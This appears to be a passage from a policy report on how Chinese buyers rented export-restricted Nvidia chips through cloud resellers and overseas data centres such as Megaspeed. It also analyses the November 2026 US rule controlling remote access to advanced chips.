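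American companies also rented chips to Chinese customers directly. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that the two companies offered these customers Nvidia servers in data centres outside China. Heise's *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft* reported that Microsoft's offer included the A100 and H100. Chinese buyers therefore did not need a reseller to get around the export ban. They may have used one for convenience, since a local supplier could bid for public tenders and take payment in yuan.

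### The tenders Reuters found

In August 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents that Chinese institutions had posted on public databases over the previous year. At least 11 institutions had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, according to *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. The details below come from Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud for access*, with sums converted at Reuters' exchange rate.

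| Buyer | What it sought | Price | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS servers with A100s and H100s | $28,000 | Yunda Technology |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | $12,000 | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA (chip design software) | Overseas AWS account for using Claude 3 | $84,000 | Not reported |
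| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing for its language model, GeoGPT | $26,000 | Not reported |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens from OpenAI's models on Azure | Not reported | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | Accounts for OpenAI's models on Azure | Not reported | Not reported |
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not reported | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management |
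| Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) | One server with eight A100s for four months | $27,000 | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology |
| Tsinghua University | At least ten servers with eight A100s each | Almost $70,000 | Beijing Parallel Technology |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four servers with A100s | Not reported | Not reported |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three-year cloud account with access to A100s | Not reported | Inner Mongolia Tongfang Exploration Technology |

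Only the first six buyers named an American cloud, so the others may have rented chips from a Chinese company. Zhejiang Lab said it never completed its purchase, and Reuters could not confirm whether the carmaker Changan went ahead.

### Legal, with some embarrassment

These rentals were generally lawful at the time because US export rules covered the export or transfer of goods, software and technology, and a customer who used a chip over a network received none of these. The US government added USTC to the Entity List in May 2024, the month after a procurement document showed that its supplier had won the contract. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called remote access a loophole that Congress was "long overdue" to address. A bill introduced that April would have let the Commerce Department regulate remote access.

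AWS told Reuters that it "complies with all applicable U.S. laws, including trade laws". Microsoft did not reply. OpenAI said it did not support its own services in China and that Microsoft's policies governed the Azure version. Google was confident its rentals were legal, according to a source in the report Heise summarised.

Using Claude raised a different problem, because Anthropic's licence prohibited access from China, including through Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS cited this licence when Reuters asked. Yet the head of its China business had promoted Claude 3 on Bedrock at a Shanghai conference that May, and the company's Chinese-language posts had advertised access to "world-class AI models". After Reuters contacted it, Amazon added notes to dozens of posts saying that some services were not available in its China regions, and deleted several others, including one that named a Chinese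 gaming company as a Claude customer. At the time, Anthropic allowed Chinese companies' subsidiaries in supported countries to use Claude, but it has since stopped doing so.

### How much computing the money bought

The six prices in the table total about $250,000. Heim and Egan's estimate of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run is about 1,400 times as much. The next table converts four of the requests into FLOP. It assumes 40 percent utilisation, as in the earlier examples, and treats an A100 as a third as fast as an H100.

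| Request | Assumption | Chip-hours | FLOP | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | All H100s, at $5 per chip-hour | 5,600 | 8 x 10^21 | 1/12,000 |
| SUSTech | The server ran for the full four months | 23,000 | 1.1 x 10^22 | 1/9,000 |
| Tsinghua University | $70,000 at AI-Galaxy's price | 56,000 | 2.7 x 10^22 | 1/3,700 |
| USTC, Suzhou | All 4,000 chips ran for 90 days | 8.6 million | 4 x 10^24 | 1/24 |

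The three smaller purchases were far too small to train a leading model from scratch, but access on this scale still lets a university teach, run experiments and adapt models that others have published.

USTC's request was much larger. The 4,000 A100s it sought would be about a sixth of the number OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, and would take about a year and a half to match that training run. Reuters reported neither the rental period nor the cloud provider, so the published documents don't show whether an American company was involved.

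The tenders give little reason to think that resellers were a route to frontier training. No reseller could supply enough linked chips for that without the cloud provider noticing the order, regardless of whose name was on the account. Chinese technology companies that wanted large clusters rented them abroad, as Tencent did in a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

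The sample may understate the total, though. Reuters looked at institutions that buy by public tender, and private companies don't have to publish their orders. A buyer trying to hide a purchase would also be less likely to name its supplier and chips in a public document.

### What AWS could have known

AWS had usage records and the IP addresses from which people managed each account. Those addresses would often have pointed to China unless people disguised their connection. If the account belonged to an intermediary, however, AWS might have had only the intermediary's name. It also could not tell whether the same university was buying through a second supplier.

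The Fujian college's tender shows how much a cloud provider can find out about an end user's activity once somebody names that user. The tender referred to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s, but at AI-Galaxy's price the college's $12,000 would have rented that many chips for less than two and a half hours. An AWS spokesperson told Reuters that the vast majority of the tender paid for skills training and that the small cloud portion "did not use any of the restricted AI chips". AWS had evidently linked the tender to records of what the college used. Reuters had supplied the connection, much as the Guardian did for Microsoft.

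AWS had little reason to make such connections itself. It could lawfully serve a Chinese university, and it had sales teams for Chinese customers in China and abroad, so knowing more about who was behind a reseller's account would not have obliged it to refuse anyone in 2024. That information would have mattered for enforcing Anthropic's licence, and would matter for any later rule that depended on the customer's identity.

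### What to change in the contracts

The simplest change would be for AWS to let resellers rent out AI chips only to customers with AWS accounts in their own names. AWS would then have a name and email domain for each customer and could add up everything that customer rented, including through other resellers if the names matched. It could also suspend one customer without cutting off everyone else who shared the reseller's account.

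AWS already had special resale rules for some services in 2021. Partners could resell its video-meeting service, Chime, only to customers in listed countries. Partners reselling Ground Station, which rents out satellite antennas, had to make sure that customers held the right licences and pass the licence details to AWS. Similar terms for servers with restricted chips could require resellers to collect the customer's registration papers, the names of its beneficial owners and the country where it will use the servers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to collect much the same information, but a cloud company could ask for it without waiting for a law.

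AWS would have to check the information itself, or at least contact the customer at an address that did not come from the reseller. It would also need the information before the customer got access. At the price assumed above, Shenzhen University's budget would have kept 64 H100s running for less than four days, so a monthly report could easily arrive after the money had run out.

Resellers may resist giving their customers' details to a company that could sell to those customers directly. Small universities would face more paperwork for purchases that pose little risk, so it would make sense to apply the stricter terms only above a certain number of chips.

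Stricter reseller terms would not bind an unofficial middleman who opens an ordinary account and sells the login. AWS could instead look for accounts whose users don't seem to match the registered owner, such as one in the name of a small trading company whose users all connect from a university's network.

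## Chinese companies renting chips in overseas data centres

Training a leading model takes far more chips than Chinese universities rented through resellers. From about 2024, Chinese technology companies rented chips on that scale in Southeast Asia and Japan. There, a local company buys the chips, installs them in a data centre and rents most of them to one customer, as in Tencent's deal in Japan. Companies that mainly rent out AI chips are known as "neoclouds", and many in Southeast Asia give Chinese customers remote access, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026).

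When a neocloud owns the chips, a small foreign company keeps the records that AWS or Microsoft would have kept, if anyone keeps them. The best-documented case is Megaspeed of Singapore, because two governments have investigated it and Reuters obtained some of its internal records.

### Who owned Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese games company in 2023. It has units in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, as the company's former chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers", without naming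 the others.

From 2023, US rules required a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. A company without a Chinese parent could generally import the same chips into Malaysia without a licence. An American seller therefore needed to know who ultimately owned its buyer.

### $13.3 billion on paper

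Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. That total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carried Reuters' breakdown, so it is not the value of the chips Megaspeed bought.

The largest hardware orders in the breakdown come to about $2.6 billion. They cover 3,450 servers with H100 chips, 3,066 with H200s, 166 with H800s and 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If each server holds eight chips and each module 72, which fits the prices, the orders total about 71,000 chips, equivalent to nearly 100,000 H100s. Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers fulfilled.

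The main customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In late 2024 the two companies had monthly agreements worth $14 million to $16 million each. By March 2025 they had an agreement running until March 2028, with refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 Blackwell modules and $1.52 billion for another 440.

Those deposits come to about $3.45 million per module. Megaspeed's own order for Blackwell modules that July priced them at about $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with extra components. Apex was therefore depositing roughly the full price of machines that another company would own. The records don't show how Megaspeed used the money, but this arrangement comes close to having someone else buy the chips for the customer.

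Two of the customer deals also match hardware orders exactly. One covers 2,248 modules, and Megaspeed ordered 2,248 H200 servers. The other adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). A Blackwell chip of this kind does about 2.5 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, so the 249 modules Megaspeed ordered in July 2025 would supply exactly that much. Megaspeed seems to have ordered whole batches of machines for a single tenant.

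A contract like this makes it easy to calculate the compute. At 40 percent utilisation, 44,820 petaflops would take about 65 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. All 1,055 modules in the March entries would take about 15 days.

### From Nvidia to an unknown user

If the suppliers delivered these orders, the chips went from Nvidia to a server maker, then to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, which put them in a building it rented. Apex then paid for computing time. The companies in this chain held different records in three countries.

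| Company | Country | What its records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | Which server makers bought the chips |
| Aivres, a server maker | United States | Who ordered the servers and where they were to go |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Which machines it owned and where they stood |
| Data-centre landlords | Malaysia | How much space and power the tenant used |
| Megaspeed | Singapore | Apex's contracts and payments |
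| Apex | Singapore | Who used the computing |

The records Reuters saw do not include the final users' names. Alibaba is the obvious candidate, but a subsidiary that buys computing can pass it on to others. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian units had about $300 million of cloud-services agreements with each other, so for some machines the customer in the Malaysian unit's accounts may have been a sister company.

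Billing addresses don't reliably show where chips end up. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025, according to *Nvidia’s Singapore ties and chip order outlook* (2026). The servers in a Singapore police investigation passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market.

### Lawful renting and alleged smuggling

Much of the coverage treats Megaspeed as one scandal, but it involves several activities with different legal positions.

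| Activity | Position before November 2026 | What is known about Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company uses chips in Malaysia over a network | Generally lawful under US rules | Apex signed for computing; the final users are unknown |
| A company with a Chinese parent receives advanced chips abroad | Needed a US licence | Singapore has named only one of its controllers |
| Someone ships the chips on to China | Needed a US licence | US officials are investigating; the records Reuters saw show no hardware reaching China |
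| Someone makes false declarations about servers in Singapore | A crime in Singapore | Police are still investigating the company |

Renting was generally permitted. The main exceptions were cases where the provider knew the customer would use the computing for weapons or military intelligence. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security brought large-scale renting under licence controls.

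### Two investigations

According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, and on 24 June American officials visited Megaspeed to check on the chips. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

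Singapore's police and customs had opened their own investigation in February 2025, but did not learn of the American one until the day of the visit, four months later. They were investigating whether someone had sent the servers on from Malaysia, contrary to what the companies had declared. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its case concerned possible false declarations.

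The police could not answer the question from records in Singapore. They asked Supermicro, an American server supplier, for information, but it cooperated only to a limited extent. In July 2025 they asked the US authorities, who also wanted to know what had happened in Asia, for help getting records held in the United States. They have repeated the request several times since September 2025, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs reported in November 2026 that it had still received little.

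A site visit can show whether the chips are where they should be, which is the main question in a smuggling case. It shows much less about who is renting them, because a rack of chips in Malaysia looks the same whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou.

Nvidia's "no sell" list also did not block every route. The order for 249 Blackwell modules, dated July 2025 in Megaspeed's records, went to Aivres, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US Entity List. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

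On 23 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies to the Entity List. American firms now need a licence to deal with them, and officials will probably refuse most applications, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). In the rule, officials cite a "significant risk" of diversion but do not claim that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

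The rule placed three of the listed companies in Malaysia, but Malaysia recognised only two, according to yam News' *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). One of the three is PT Megaspeed International, and "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company.

### Alice Huang and the denials

The case became famous in October 2026, when media reports alleged that Alice Huang had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and had passed information to Beijing. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her, a claim that nobody has publicly proved, according to *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026). China calls the accusations groundless. Reuters could not verify the reports or her alleged links to the Chinese government. Jensen Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

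Singapore never investigated her for espionage. In February 2026 its police concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations, but they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

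Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and says Alice Huang has had no role there since August 2025 (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026). It also says it cooperated with the American inspections, and it has hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). A census could do a lot to answer the smuggling allegation if the firm published serial numbers and locations, but it would not identify who used the chips remotely.

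Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and will contest its listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Both denials could be true even if Alibaba used every chip in the contracts, because renting them was not diversion under the earlier rules.

### INF Tech in Indonesia and ByteDance in Malaysia

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a simpler case, in which Aivres sold 32 racks holding about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telephone company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai, so no chips had to be moved to China. INF Tech said that it did no military research.

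At 40 percent utilisation, the cluster could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is above the European Union's threshold and below California's. American authorities could get the sales records from Aivres, but those records would lead to Indosat, a well-known company with ordinary reasons to buy AI chips. The contract naming INF Tech was in Indonesia, and the start-up would have the best record of the jobs it ran.

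In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, planned a much larger deployment of about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Aolani would get the Nvidia chips through a server maker, own them and rent them to ByteDance. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Aolani's contract would identify the customer, and the machines would be under Malaysian jurisdiction, but only ByteDance would know what it ran on them.

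That gap matters more for ByteDance than for most tenants, because ByteDance also needs chips for the systems that recommend videos to its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems from its new licence requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). These systems need training too, so a classifier that correctly recognised training would still not show whether the exemption applied.

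### What the owner of a leased cluster can see

When a customer rents servers by the hour, the cloud provider records each time one starts or stops. A customer who ran 100 servers three times a day for 90 days would generate 27,000 start times and 27,000 stop times, which a monitor could search for patterns.

When a tenant leases the same 100 servers for 90 days, the owner may record only the delivery and return dates. The rent is fixed, so the owner has no commercial need to measure use. Tenants of dedicated clusters often rent bare machines and install their own software to control who can log in and which jobs run when. The tenant would then hold the login records and internet addresses that helped investigators elsewhere.

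The owner can still calculate an upper limit on the computation done, as a cloud company can from a bill. At 44,820 petaflops, Apex could do at most 3.5 x 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough for three training runs at California's threshold.

Telemetry would help, and an owner could require it in the lease. But tenants would probably object, and few neoclouds have much reason to insist. A large cloud company can lose a suspicious customer without much harm, but a neocloud that loses its main tenant may lose most of its income. Megaspeed might also have had to return billions of dollars in deposits.

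A data centre's landlord can measure a tenant's power use, and the tenant cannot easily withhold this information because the landlord supplies the electricity. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts of capacity from DayOne, a data-centre company. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a method that looks for the regular fluctuations training causes in a site's power use. It should work best where one tenant runs one large job, because other customers' work would blur the signal. To learn who was training, someone would then have to combine the landlord's readings with the neocloud's customer contract. In Megaspeed's case, different companies held these, probably in different countries.

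A data centre operator can also end a tenant's contract. DayOne told its lenders in late November that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit, and Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reported that DayOne's plans to sell shares to the public were on hold. DayOne acted after the US government put its tenant on the Entity List, 17 months after inspectors visited Megaspeed.

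## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia and Indonesia because BIS had decided in January 2009 that supplying computing power is not an export. BIS explained this in a letter to a company that had asked how the Export Administration Regulations applied to grid and cloud computing. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 works around the letter without withdrawing it.

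### The 2009 letter

The company wrote to BIS in October 2008, when Amazon's EC2 was two years old. It explained that a provider could not see which program a customer ran, and that cloud software sends work to whichever machines are free, so nobody could tell which computer a customer was using. BIS (2009) answered the company's five questions.

| The company's question | BIS's answer | BIS's reasoning |
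|---|---|---|
| Do the export rules cover the service of supplying computing power? | No | The provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology |
| Can the service need a licence anyway? | Sometimes | Americans need a licence for any service they know will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere |
| Is the provider the exporter of the results a customer takes abroad? | No | The customer gets the main benefit of sending the data |
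| Do bans on who may use certain exported computers apply to a cloud? | Not if nobody can tell which machine a user reaches | The bans concern single machines with identifiable users |
| Must the provider ask about a customer's nationality? | No | The export rules do not cover the service |

The bans in the fourth question kept nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using computers exported under a particular licence exemption. The missile rule did not require providers to ask about nationality either. A provider that knew a customer was working on missiles had to consider the customer's location but not its nationality. BIS also warned that Treasury sanctions might require a separate licence for some countries and people.

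The reasoning depends on what crosses a border. A foreign customer sends data and gets results back, but the machine does not move. A company asked BIS whether the same reasoning covered online stores whose customers use a program on the provider's server without downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS agreed that this involved no export of software. Foreign government offices could therefore use certain encryption programs on an American server without a licence, even where they would have needed one to receive a copy.

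Neither opinion considered what would happen if the United States stopped selling a kind of computer to a country whose companies could still rent it.

### The gap after October 2022

The chip controls of 7 October 2022 left a gap for remote access. According to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), they covered advanced chips, computers containing such chips and certain chipmaking items, all of which have to be shipped. In November 2023 BIS extended the controls to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever they operated. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company then needed a licence to receive a single H100, but not to rent thousands of them in a nearby building.

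The Biden administration tried to close the gap in its last days. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports, partly to restrict China's use of offshore data centres, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That month BIS also warned, in a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A data centre that knew only that its Chinese tenant was training a chatbot could continue to serve it.

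In January 2026 BIS loosened the rules on selling chips to China directly. It had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but it now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. The seller has to meet several conditions, which the Federal Register (2026) lists:

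- an independent laboratory tests every shipment before it leaves the United States
- shipments of a product to China and Macau stay at or below half the amount sold for use in the United States
- the buyer runs rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely

According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the seller must also certify that neither the buyer nor anyone with remote access is a prohibited user, such as a military one. A licensed Chinese buyer of H200s therefore had to screen its remote users, while a data centre in Malaysia with the same chips generally did not.

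After the Diffusion Rule lapsed, some companies were unsure whether the 2023 controls on overseas subsidiaries still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). It added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using chips they already had "until further notice" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

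Congress was considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access itself. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill in 2025, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House had passed the bill by November 2026, but it had not become law.

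### What triggers a licence

The November rule requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from China or certain other countries. BIS set the limit at 12,000,000 TPP, added up over all the chips involved. The rule still doesn't define renting out a chip as an export.

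The rule covers customers from Macau and from Country Group D:5, the US list of more than 20 countries under an arms embargo. China is on the list, and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. The rule depends on where the customer comes from, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries. A data centre in Norway needs a licence if it provides enough compute to a company from Shenzhen.

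The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a Malaysian company imports chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer, it needs a licence for the change of use, even though the chips have not moved. This applies even if the company bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The company still needs a licence if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

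BIS decides on licences case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The table applies it to some simple cases.

| Chips and customer | Licence for the remote access? |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, rented to a company based in China | Yes |
| The same chips, rented to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| The same chips, rented to a Chinese online shop to recommend products | No |
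| 500 H100s in Malaysia, rented to a company based in China | No, unless linked sites bring the total above the limit |
| 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, rented to a French company | No |
| 1,000 H100s in Virginia, rented to a company based in China | Apparently not |

In the last case the chips never leave the United States, so nobody exports them, and under the 2009 letter renting them out is still a service. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. This gap is less serious than the one abroad, because American authorities can demand records from a data centre in Virginia far more easily than from one in Johor. But the Commerce Department never finalised its 2024 proposal to make American providers verify their foreign customers' identities.

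### Who counts as a Chinese company

In 2009 a provider did not have to ask about nationality. Under the new rule, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must do thorough due diligence on their customers, including checking whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even indirectly. The licence depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

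This test works well for a large corporate group. A data centre can usually find out that its Singapore tenant belongs to a company in Hangzhou, since parent companies appear in registries and annual reports. The test works less well for a start-up with an office in Singapore and two owners who live in Shenzhen. The start-up has no parent company, so the data centre would have to work out where its headquarters really are. The 2024 proposal would instead have required the name of anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer.

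The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre must look beyond the tenant named on the contract if that tenant passes the computing on to someone else. According to ABC News, data centres that serve companies from the listed countries must identify the end users. That is difficult when there are several companies between the chips and the user, as at Megaspeed. A supplier is responsible only for what it knows, but the export rules define knowledge broadly. A supplier would struggle to claim ignorance if one tenant with no known business of its own took every chip in a building.

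### Linked sites, existing customers and recommender systems

BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as one. Otherwise an operator could divide a large cluster between two buildings and stay under the limit in each. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Separate sites would also make the capacity easier for an inspector to count.

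It is easy to show that sites are linked when one company owns them all. But a customer that rents from two unrelated companies can connect the machines with its own software, and the two owners might not know about each other.

The lawyers' summaries also describe the limit differently. Morrison Foerster writes of compute that a data centre provides to "companies" from the listed countries, while Wiley writes of compute provided to "an entity". The difference matters to a data centre with ten Chinese tenants who each rent 100 H100s, because together they exceed the limit but none comes near it alone. It would be useful for BIS to settle this after the public comments.

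Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every year, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it needs for a long lease. Ninety days is also long enough for Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, to pass California's threshold with the capacity from a single contract.

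The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS reasons that these "do not pose the same national security threat". That is probably right, but this is the one place where a licence depends on what the customer does with the chips, which the provider normally cannot see. A company could use the same chips for recommendations in March and for training a language model in April. The provider would then need a licence, but it might find out only if the customer told it or if it watched the chips closely.

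### Five more countries

BIS also now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customer is. It says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if someone files reports on the shipments. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), these reports are due monthly. The exemption covers only the shipping licence, so an American cloud company in Singapore still needs the remote-access licence to rent more than the limit to Chinese customers.

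Unlike the licences, the reports would give BIS a regular record of how many chips American companies send to each country. This could help with oversight, because an inspector needs such a figure to check whether a provider has accounted for all its machines.

### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach 12,000,000 TPP. Since TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, dividing by 16 gives the speed for 16-bit numbers, which is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 x 10^17, operations per second.

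At 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

7.5 x 10^17 x 0.4 x 7.8 x 10^6 = 2.3 x 10^24 FLOP

This is about a fortieth of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a quarter of the European Union's. A customer at the limit would need almost 13 months to reach the European figure and more than ten years to reach California's. Renting that many H100s for 90 days at $5 per chip-hour would cost about $8 million, so the rule covers customers far smaller than the few firms Egan and Heim had in mind.

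Because the limit is on speed, fewer chips are needed to reach it as chips get faster. It equals about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s or 300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Blackwell chips come in racks of 72, so a fifth rack would put a customer over the limit. By contrast, AWS caps its chip reservations at 256 servers, which allows more compute with each new generation.

Journalists have reported several orders that show where the limit falls. Not all of them would have needed a licence, because that also depends on where the chips were.

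| Customer | Chips | Total TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern University of Science and Technology | 8 A100s | 40,000 | 1/300 |
| University of Science and Technology of China, Suzhou | 4,000 A100s | 20 million | 1.7 times |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | 92 million | 8 times |
| Apex, one contract | 44,820 petaflops | 720 million | 60 times |
| ByteDance's plan in Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwell | 1.4 billion | 120 times |

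The limit separates a university renting a server or two from a company renting a cluster, which seems sensible. The three commercial deals are so far above it that no reasonable counting error would bring them under it.

### Capacity and nationality, not training runs

To apply the limit, a provider needs to know only which chips it has rented out, how many, and to whom, all of which should be in the contract. It does not have to estimate utilisation or take readings from the chips. It also knows whether a rental is within the limit before the customer starts work, whereas the half-yearly audit of customers' compute that Avellar and Grunewald proposed would often have come after the run was over. Even the owner of a leased cluster who records only the delivery and return dates could comply.

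The drawback of this simplicity is that the limit isn't tied to any particular training run. It is the same whether a customer uses 2,000 H100s to train one large model, train a hundred small ones or run a chatbot. BIS intends this, at least in part, because its stated aim is to control computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models. It lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers, and a finished model could help with any of them.

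The limit also does not restrict the size of a training run. A Chinese company that keeps 700 H100s for three years can do about 2.6 x 10^25 FLOP without a licence, more than it took to train GPT-4, though the resulting model would be badly out of date. A French or Emirati company can rent 100,000 chips and train a model with 10^27 FLOP without needing the remote-access licence. This is a large omission for anyone concerned about dangerous AI systems in general, but BIS wrote the rule as an export control aimed at particular countries.

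Like other compute thresholds, the fixed limit will also become looser as training methods improve, even though it tracks the speed of chips exactly. At the slowest estimated rate of improvement, 760 H100s will do in 2028 what about 6,800 did in 2026.

### Who wrote it, and how fast

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the work on it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury had been quarrelling over Megaspeed with the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS will now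 have to enforce the rule.

BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS did not ask for comments first, citing its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rule is "interim final", which means it applies at once and the agency can change it later. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal went through the normal procedure, with comments first, and never took effect.

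Comments are due by 19 January 2027, only four weeks before the 90-day period ends, so some data centres will probably have to apply for a licence before BIS has settled what the limit covers. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period.

### The dispute over past deployments

In the rule, BIS makes a series of assertions about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies had already used remotely. The law firm Morrison Foerster objects to these assertions, calling them "significant but contestable". They matter to companies that rented out chips before November 2026. A new rule normally applies from its start date, but a claim about what the old rules meant could expose these companies to penalties for earlier deals.

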